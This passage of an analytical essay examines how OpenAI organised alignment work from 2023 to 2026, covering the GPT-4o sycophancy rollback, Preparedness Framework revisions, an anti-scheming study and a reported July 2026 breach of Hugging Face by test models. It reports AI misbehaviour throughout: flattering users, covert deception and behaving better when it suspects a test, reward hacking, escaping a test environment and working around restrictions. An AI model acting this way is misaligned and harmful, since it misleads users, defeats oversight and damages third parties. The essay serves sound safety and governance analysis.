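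This gap predates the separate Superalignment team, so creating the team cannot have been its original cause. In March 2023, when Jan Leike was still one of two people leading alignment work on GPT-4, OpenAI had given sycophancy no more than a footnote. At most, the division into three teams left the gap open. Of the four ways a separate team might harm work on current models, the lack of a clear owner fits this case best.

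Other alignment work continued under new names. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 listed a "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment" group, and Leike also appeared among those who worked on refusals and model safety. The equivalent headings for GPT-4o, post-training and "Preparedness, Safety, Policy", did not contain the word alignment, and Leike appeared only under additional leadership. This is consistent with Leike's account that other teams took over the practical work. But most of the results those teams published concerned harmful content and attacks, so the change of name does not explain the lack of published results on flattery.

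Some of the work came too late to affect a release. Apollo tested GPT-4o only after its text version was on sale, and OpenAI had not yet trained a model on the Model Spec when it published the draft. Superalignment's critic models arrived after GPT-4o's launch. But safety research could reach customers quickly when it addressed a problem that OpenAI already measured, as the rule-based rewards did.

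The public evidence shows which problems OpenAI chose to report on, but not how many people or how much computing power it assigned to each. Credits list names but not hours, and some people appear under several headings. Leike's estimate of the staff working on ChatGPT doesn't divide them by problem. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Lead, Safety Research* gives Safety Systems the task of detecting misalignment through research based on current models, but it is undated and may describe a later period. OpenAI may also have tested for sycophancy without publishing the results.

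## What does the 2025 sycophancy failure in ChatGPT show?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without a published test for sycophancy. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later added employees' recollections in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former staff.

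### How the update reached users

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines the promising ones. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which score answers on, for example, whether they are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

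The new model did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

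Before each release, experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault before the release.

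OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

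That earlier version dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The April update was therefore the most obvious part of a longer problem, which withdrawing it only partly solved.

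### How approval turns into flattery

People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know whether its advice was good. OpenAI similarly said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users also have a personal stake that hired raters lack, since a user is often judging feedback on her own business plan, while a hired rater follows written instructions to judge feedback on a stranger's. Sharma and colleagues had already found that agreement with the user's views helped predict which answers people preferred, so thumbs-up data probably strengthened an existing bias.

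An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in training can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the model can give the woman with the café plan an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal favours honesty, and the approval signal favours flattery. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
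| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Approval signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Flattery scores higher than honesty overall once approval counts for more than about 43% of the total. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot, and even while the main signal still scores honesty higher.

OpenAI believed that something similar had happened. Its early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the underlying problem affected the whole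 industry and that fully solving it would take substantial changes in how developers train models.

The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If developers train a model to please users and then ask users whether it pleases them, a good result is no evidence that the model is honest. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose post Fortune quoted, guessed that flattering answers win when people compare two side by side but become annoying when every answer flatters. This would explain why the release went badly after a good test result.

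The people who complained may also have been an unusually vocal minority. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August, some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. The A/B test may have correctly shown what most people liked, but that was the wrong thing to measure.

### A known fault and no test for it

OpenAI knew about the danger of sycophancy. By April 2025 its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, which the 2024 draft had not done. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy before a release, although Sharma and colleagues had published a test for sycophancy 18 months earlier. Employees told the Times that OpenAI was working on one.

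OpenAI wrote that the tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although it also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mostly to track its progress over time. When monitoring use after release, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

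On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was staff judgement. It would let some users try new versions early, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not say which team could block a release on these grounds.

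### Measurements since the update

OpenAI reported its progress that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the faster model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

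This is good evidence of improvement, with some reservations. The comparison was with the GPT-4o version in use at the time, so it doesn't show how bad the withdrawn update was. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, which may have made the model more honest or taught it to flatter in ways the scoring system doesn't detect. The A/B results are more convincing because they came from a random sample of answers to real users, but OpenAI called them preliminary.

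GPT-4o remained available to some users for months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT only in February 2026, when it still scored higher for sycophancy than any of the company's other models, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

OpenAI has since regularly published results on emotional reliance, in which someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships, obligations or their own well-being. It simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of answers that comply with its policies. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.9% for the model it was replacing, which OpenAI considered broadly comparable. The same report gave 98.7% for GPT-5.3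 Instant, down from 99.2% in March, so small differences between reports mean little. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

The August report has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure it privately. A chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making anyone emotionally dependent, so good scores on emotional reliance don't show that the woman with the café plan would now get an honest answer.

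### Users in crisis and the lawsuits

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention, these figures come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap.

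The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway. They are also uncertain, because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. They date from after GPT-5 became the default, so they can't show whether the April update made matters worse.

Tests of GPT-5 gave evidence that reducing sycophancy had not been enough. In deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the October version. In conversations about other mental health problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

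Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and other harm. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week of October 2026. The April 2025 update was in use for about five days, so it can't by itself account for harm that developed over months. In one prominent case, a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT about suicide began in March 2025, before OpenAI had released the update.

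### Was the 2023 division to blame?

The April update only partly fits the complaint that OpenAI's 2023 division of safety work left nobody responsible for misalignment in released models. The Model Behavior team was in charge of ChatGPT's tone and noticed the problem, but its objection was not enough to delay the release.

The timing weakens the case against the 2023 structure. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team eleven months earlier and could have made someone responsible for the alignment of released models in that time. The lack of a sycophancy test also predated the structure. The structure may still have had a lasting effect if it encouraged OpenAI to build its release tests around misuse and catastrophic abilities, since those tests remained after the team was gone. This is plausible, but neither OpenAI's two posts nor the Times investigation traces the missing test to the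 2023 structure.

The loss of alignment staff is a weaker explanation. The researchers who left in 2024 might have finished a sycophancy test sooner, but OpenAI still had enough expertise to suspect the fault. By April 2025 it had a written rule against sycophancy, researchers working on related problems, and testers who sensed that something was wrong, yet it released the model anyway. The Times investigation doesn't mention the researchers' departure as a cause, though its reporters were investigating harm to users and may not have asked about it.

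OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure. It needed billions of dollars from investors and was competing with Google. In October 2025, six months after the update, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. But there is no public evidence that a deadline forced the April release. OpenAI had expected the update to be too subtle to need an announcement, which suggests the release was more routine than rushed. The pressure is clearer in OpenAI's decision to keep the March version for its other strengths.

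Reliance on usage metrics has the best support, because OpenAI and its employees agree that the company gave good user data more weight than the testers' doubts. User approval also helped shape the model during training. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired a firm in early 2023 to measure how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

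A reliable sycophancy test with the power to block a release would probably have stopped the update, even if OpenAI had kept its 2023 division of safety work. Without such a test, OpenAI would probably have released the update on the same metrics even if it had never divided that work. The division could at most help explain why the test took so long to arrive. A simpler explanation is that product teams had little reason to look for a fault that users seemed to enjoy. OpenAI's internal records of who proposed a sycophancy test, and when, would be better evidence on this point than anything it has published.

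## What changed after OpenAI gave up the division?

ChatGPT's sycophancy failure in April 2025 came eleven months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and moved the researchers to other groups. If the 2023 division had kept alignment research away from released models, the alignment of those models should have improved once it ended. This is only a rough test, because OpenAI's models became far more capable between May 2024 and late 2026 and the company kept rearranging its safety teams.

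### AGI as a series of steps

In March 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, an essay on the principles behind its safety work. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump from AI systems "solving toy problems" to systems changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If AGI arrives in one jump, a company can learn little about it from today's models and can only rehearse, by treating weak models as though they were dangerous. If AGI arrives gradually, the best way to make the next system safe is to watch how people use the current one and correct what goes wrong. A team that worked only on superintelligence would then miss much of the useful evidence.

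OpenAI did not itself draw that conclusion about teams in its essay, and it doesn't follow that long-term research can wait. OpenAI warned against assuming "alignment by default" and described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It wanted safety methods that would work on models smarter than people, and admitted that using AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". Long-term safety research is slow however AGI arrives, and urgent product work can still crowd it out.

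The essay also makes the change of view look bigger than it was. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers already expected a "somewhat continuous" transition, and Leike's 2023 plan was to align each model with help from the one before. As an example of its older approach, the company gave GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld because it feared malicious use. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting history" about that launch, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the essay was mostly very good, but in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

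OpenAI's use of the word "misaligned" changed more clearly. In the 2023 announcement and framework, the company had mostly kept such language for future systems. The essay lists misaligned AI as one of three kinds of failure that OpenAI saw "from today's AI systems", along with misuse and disruption to society. It defines misalignment as behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, and gives the example of an AI that influences people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. The chatbot that praised the bad café plan fits this definition.

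### Misalignment in the new Preparedness Framework

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that had been in beta since 2023. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers two main ways a model could cause severe harm: a malicious user could direct it, or a misaligned model could act alone. OpenAI's request for evidence of alignment had taken up only one sentence of the old version and applied only to models at the critical level.

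OpenAI now listed five grounds for judging that a misaligned model would not do severe harm. The model might be unable to do such harm by itself. It might reliably apply human values in unfamiliar situations, or reliably follow even vague instructions. People and other AI systems might supervise it well enough to stop it in time. Or it might have no means of doing damage in its environment, for example because it lacks internet access. OpenAI could rely on one of these grounds or combine several.

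The company also suggested ways to check each claim. To test supervision, it could deliberately train a hostile model and measure how often the monitors caught it. The Superalignment team had planned a similar test in 2023, so the company's release rules now included one of the team's ideas, though only as an example.

OpenAI listed "lying to the user to appease them" as one sign that a model doesn't follow instructions. Nine days later, it began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o so flattering. The framework would not have stopped that release, because it covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

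OpenAI also sorted dangerous abilities into two groups. It tests models for "tracked" abilities before release, and a model that reaches the "high" threshold must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. "Research" abilities have no such thresholds, but OpenAI promised to study them, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI put most of the abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous in the research group.

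| Ability | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research, including work on itself | Part of "model autonomy", a scored category | Tracked |
| Copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown | Part of "model autonomy" | Research |
| Carrying out a long plan without human direction | Part of "model autonomy" | Research |
| Deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safeguards | Some tests of deception under "persuasion" | Research |
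| Doing badly in safety tests on purpose | No category | Research |

OpenAI's rules on self-copying became weaker in 2025. Under the 2023 rules, a model able to copy itself past OpenAI's security would have scored critical, and the company would have had to stop developing it. The 2025 rules set no separate threshold for that ability. OpenAI said its account of how such harm would come about was not yet mature enough, and that it might start tracking the ability later.

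In another respect, the new framework was an improvement. OpenAI now wanted to measure a model's "propensity" to underperform deliberately or undermine safeguards, as well as its ability to do so. The 2023 tests had not measured propensity.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the treatment of misalignment "much better" than before but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objected that only one tracked category, cybersecurity, triggered those safeguards.

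### A dispute over when the safeguards apply

That objection became a practical problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as high risk in cybersecurity, although OpenAI said in its safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale.

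The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

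The watchdog's reading fits the framework's text better. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in its description of the cyber risk but did not make the required safeguards conditional on it. A reader could still reasonably conclude that the safeguards address only the risk described beside them.

Long-range autonomy's status as only a research category mattered because, under OpenAI's interpretation, the company used this ability to decide whether protections against misalignment applied. OpenAI was still learning to measure it. The company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to assess the ability, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

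### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI was meanwhile studying misalignment in models that people already used. Its most direct work was a joint study with Apollo Research, which had tested GPT-4 as a stock trader in 2023. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers found such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and in models from Google and Anthropic.

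Scheming is hard to train away because punishment can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The researchers tried to avoid this by training versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse and ask for help if they couldn't comply. The researchers hoped the models would apply these rules in situations they had not met in training.

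The training data included examples that discouraged the models from refusing ordinary requests, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure…*. OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations. The tests covered more than 180 situations in 26 groups. Different researchers built the tests using different methods, so a model could not pass just by repeating what it had learned in training.

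| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in the specially built tests, but deception in the more ordinary conversations fell by only a little over half. OpenAI cautioned that the reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured the two differently. The conversations also included prompts likely to provoke deception, so 31.4% is not the rate across all ChatGPT conversations. Still, these conversations were closer than the tests to what a customer might meet, such as a chatbot that claims to have fixed a program when it hasn't.

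The models may also have taken fewer covert actions partly because they recognised the tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the training made such remarks more common. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. Ordinary training to make models more capable had also increased their awareness of being tested.

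To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it suspects a test, but does so 2% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluations, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4%. When customers use the model and it has little reason to suspect a test, the true rate could be close to 2%. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo could say how much of the improvement they actually measured came from awareness of being tested.

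Two further experiments suggest that safety training can wear off. The Decoder reported that the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later alignment training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back. In the other experiment, they trained a model for safety and then for performance alone, and its deceptive actions increased again. A company that leaves alignment to an early stage of training, or to a team that works apart from the people who improve performance, could lose much of the benefit without noticing.

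OpenAI still called harmful scheming "a future risk category", but it was now measuring early signs of that risk in current models. It had no evidence that its released models could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways, and it considered it far more typical for models to falsely claim they had finished a task. The Superalignment team had already experimented on GPT-4 before OpenAI gave up the division, but the study with Apollo dealt more directly with things released models did wrong.

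### One reorganisation after another

OpenAI's next team with "alignment" in its name was Mission Alignment, which Sam Altman announced in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Joshua Achiam led it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor, but Superalignment had a very different purpose, which was to work out how to supervise a superhuman machine. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven employees when the company broke it up in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

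OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team moved under the company's new chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the others would go.

A larger change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the newly appointed vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. This put the surviving part of the 2023 structure that dealt with released products under an executive who was also responsible for research. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

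In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and quoted the company's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

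In both accounts, senior people handle separate kinds of risk, and nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned some of this work to staff within existing teams. The accounts differ on whether the result is still a Preparedness team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks, which matters for a danger that depends on several abilities at once, such as a model that can hack well and work alone for days. Jain could combine the separate assessments, but OpenAI didn't explain in its reply how she would.

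Many experienced people also left that summer. Besides Heidecke, they included Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models. The departures were part of a wider leadership change before OpenAI's expected stock market listing, which one of Axios' sources saw as an overdue removal of underperforming managers. The safety staff's successors had to take over while the teams were still changing.

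### Early influence or independence

Chen justified the July merger by saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The GPT-4o update illustrates his point, because a safety researcher involved in choosing the training rewards could have objected while a change was still easy to make, before OpenAI had a finished model and good results from users to weigh against the objection.

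The Next Web summarised critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less ability to delay or block a product, than a team that reports separately. Under the new arrangement, Jain might have to recommend delaying a model that her own boss, Glaese, is responsible for developing. Glaese would then have to weigh that recommendation against the model's development before anyone above her heard the argument.

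The merger took away less formal power than it might seem, because safety staff had no veto before it. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends how to handle severe risks, but the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision. OpenAI stated that its leaders could also decide without the group, and that the group could not "filibuster". Independence can still give safety staff a separate way to report bad news to those leaders.

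The board of directors offers one such route, since it can reverse management's decisions and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. OpenAI later strengthened the committee by adding Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at the company until 2021 and helped develop RLHF, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano doesn't report to the research executive, but a board committee usually depends on staff to notice a fault and describe it accurately, so his appointment can't replace independence lower in the company.

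### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them to do it, so this was misalignment in existing models, one of which OpenAI had released.

An internal OpenAI team had noticed related misbehaviour about two months earlier, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company did not know what its models had done until about a week after the breach. It contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July and found evidence three days later that its own models were responsible, according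 to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigation also pointed to problems in training. Models had sometimes been rewarded for using methods their developers never intended. In one case, a model copied an answer it was supposed to work out itself, and the training process scored this as a success. Axios reported OpenAI's view that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. Researchers had known about this fault, called reward hacking, long before 2023. OpenAI said it had corrected the vast majority of the cases it found, but that some could still be missed as training tasks became more complex.

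The dispute about the misalignment safeguards then returned. In February OpenAI had said they didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because it lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder asking "where are the safeguards now". Other experts thought the models had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. It said it was conducting a review, and it asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse a week of the models' activity.

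### The pause in training

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra, which had no part in the July incident. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". It was using its main alignment techniques at more stages, improving its reward models to discourage unsafe shortcuts, and training models to be more honest about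 what they had done.

In 2023 OpenAI had asked for evidence of alignment only when a model reached the critical level, but now it wanted that evidence during training. This made alignment part of the ordinary work of building models, much as Chen had argued it should be. It also addressed the problem in the anti-scheming study, where later training for performance had undone earlier training for honesty. But OpenAI did not publish a standard for how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence for a later model was sufficient.

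OpenAI's monitoring had not previously covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new rules extended it to all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They also changed how staff should respond to a warning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the evaluation had continued unless someone decided to stop it.

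OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is not comparable with the 20% of its computing power that the company had promised to Superalignment, which was a share of a much larger total. Still, OpenAI was now accepting large costs and delays for safety, whereas people familiar with Superalignment said it had repeatedly refused that team extra chips. By August 2026, unlike in Superalignment's time, the danger had already embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company.

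### Had integration worked?

OpenAI's best argument for integration came from another model, designed to work for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unapproved actions and work around restrictions, behavior that the usual tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

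This is close to what OpenAI had promised in its 2025 essay, since people learned from a current system and used the lessons to make it safer. The company described the episode in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day it found evidence that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Working close to the models let staff notice misbehaviour early in both cases, but they suspended the model in the first and let the test continue in the second.

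The missed warnings date from May and June, before Glaese took over the safety teams, so most of this can't be credited to or blamed on the July merger. But the missed warnings are evidence against the looser integration that began in May 2024. Two years later, the training process was still rewarding some of the behaviour it should have discouraged, and no one had stopped the tests in response to an internal team's observation.

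Yet the number of incidents before and after May 2024 can't by itself show whether the separate team worked better. GPT-4 could not have carried out an attack like the one in July 2026, however misaligned it might have been. If a model tries to cheat as often as its predecessor but is much better at it, its developers will see more serious incidents even when their safety work is just as good. OpenAI also tested its later models harder and gave them far more time and freedom, which created more chances for something to go wrong.

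By the summer of 2026, OpenAI understood the danger of misalignment well but had not applied its protections consistently. Its 2023 framework had included a test in which a model tried to get past the defences around its own weights. In April 2025 it listed ways to contain and monitor a misaligned model, and that September it published evidence that training could reduce covert behaviour without eliminating it. Giving up the division had made misalignment part of the work on current models, but it took a serious incident for OpenAI to make evidence of alignment a condition of further training.

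## Did laboratories with other structures do better?

OpenAI's worst known alignment failures came after it disbanded its separate alignment team, but its models were also more capable by then. Anthropic and Google DeepMind built rival models over the same years and organised their safety staff differently, so comparing the three companies is another way to judge how much the structure mattered.

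### Who worked on released models

Anthropic kept its alignment researchers close to its products. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team to look for ways the company's own alignment methods and tests could fail. By October 2025 the team was reviewing an assessment of models already on sale, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the assessment under review, estimated the risk that the Claude models in use that summer would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

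Several of the Anthropic researchers who assessed released models also did long-term research, including work on scheming. Bowman, Hubinger and a third contributor, Fabien Roger, had studied how a model might fake good behaviour during training to avoid being changed.

Anthropic's formal rules were slower to change. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had so far applied mainly to misuse. They produced their report as practice for requirements that might apply later. In 2025 Anthropic had people looking for misalignment in its products, but its policy did not yet require a report like theirs.

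Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation in February 2024, led by Anca Dragan. It combined a new AGI safety team with teams building safeguards into Gemini, Google's main family of models. That August, Dragan and two colleagues wrote that one group of the AGI safety researchers studied alignment, including scalable oversight, while another tested models for dangerous abilities. Researchers focused on long-term risks therefore also helped test current models.

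Both companies set up these arrangements in the months before OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. They avoided OpenAI's sharp separation between alignment research and released products. But putting people in the same organisation doesn't give any of them the power to delay a model that users like, a power OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

### When misalignment entered the model reports

The order in which the laboratories published tests for misalignment does not neatly match what we might expect if closer contact helped, which is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have published before OpenAI.

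| Date | Company | Tests in the report on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4's ability to copy itself and acquire resources |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Scheming by o1-preview, tested by Apollo Research |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Hidden goals, deception, sycophancy and self-preservation in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight |
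| August 2025 | OpenAI | Sycophancy in GPT-5 |

OpenAI published tests for scheming eight months before Anthropic's assessment, when OpenAI's separate team no longer existed. Anthropic's assessment, which the company described as its first detailed one, was much broader. Google DeepMind's tests measured what Gemini could do, much as Preparedness had in 2023, and provided little evidence of what it tended to do.

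Anthropic published results on sycophancy only about three months before OpenAI did. In May 2025, weeks after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, Anthropic reported finding no serious sycophancy in Claude Opus 4. OpenAI (2025) described the results it released with GPT-5 in August as its first public evaluations of the problem. The embarrassment over GPT-4o is enough to explain OpenAI's timing, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of team structure.

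### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow the tests.

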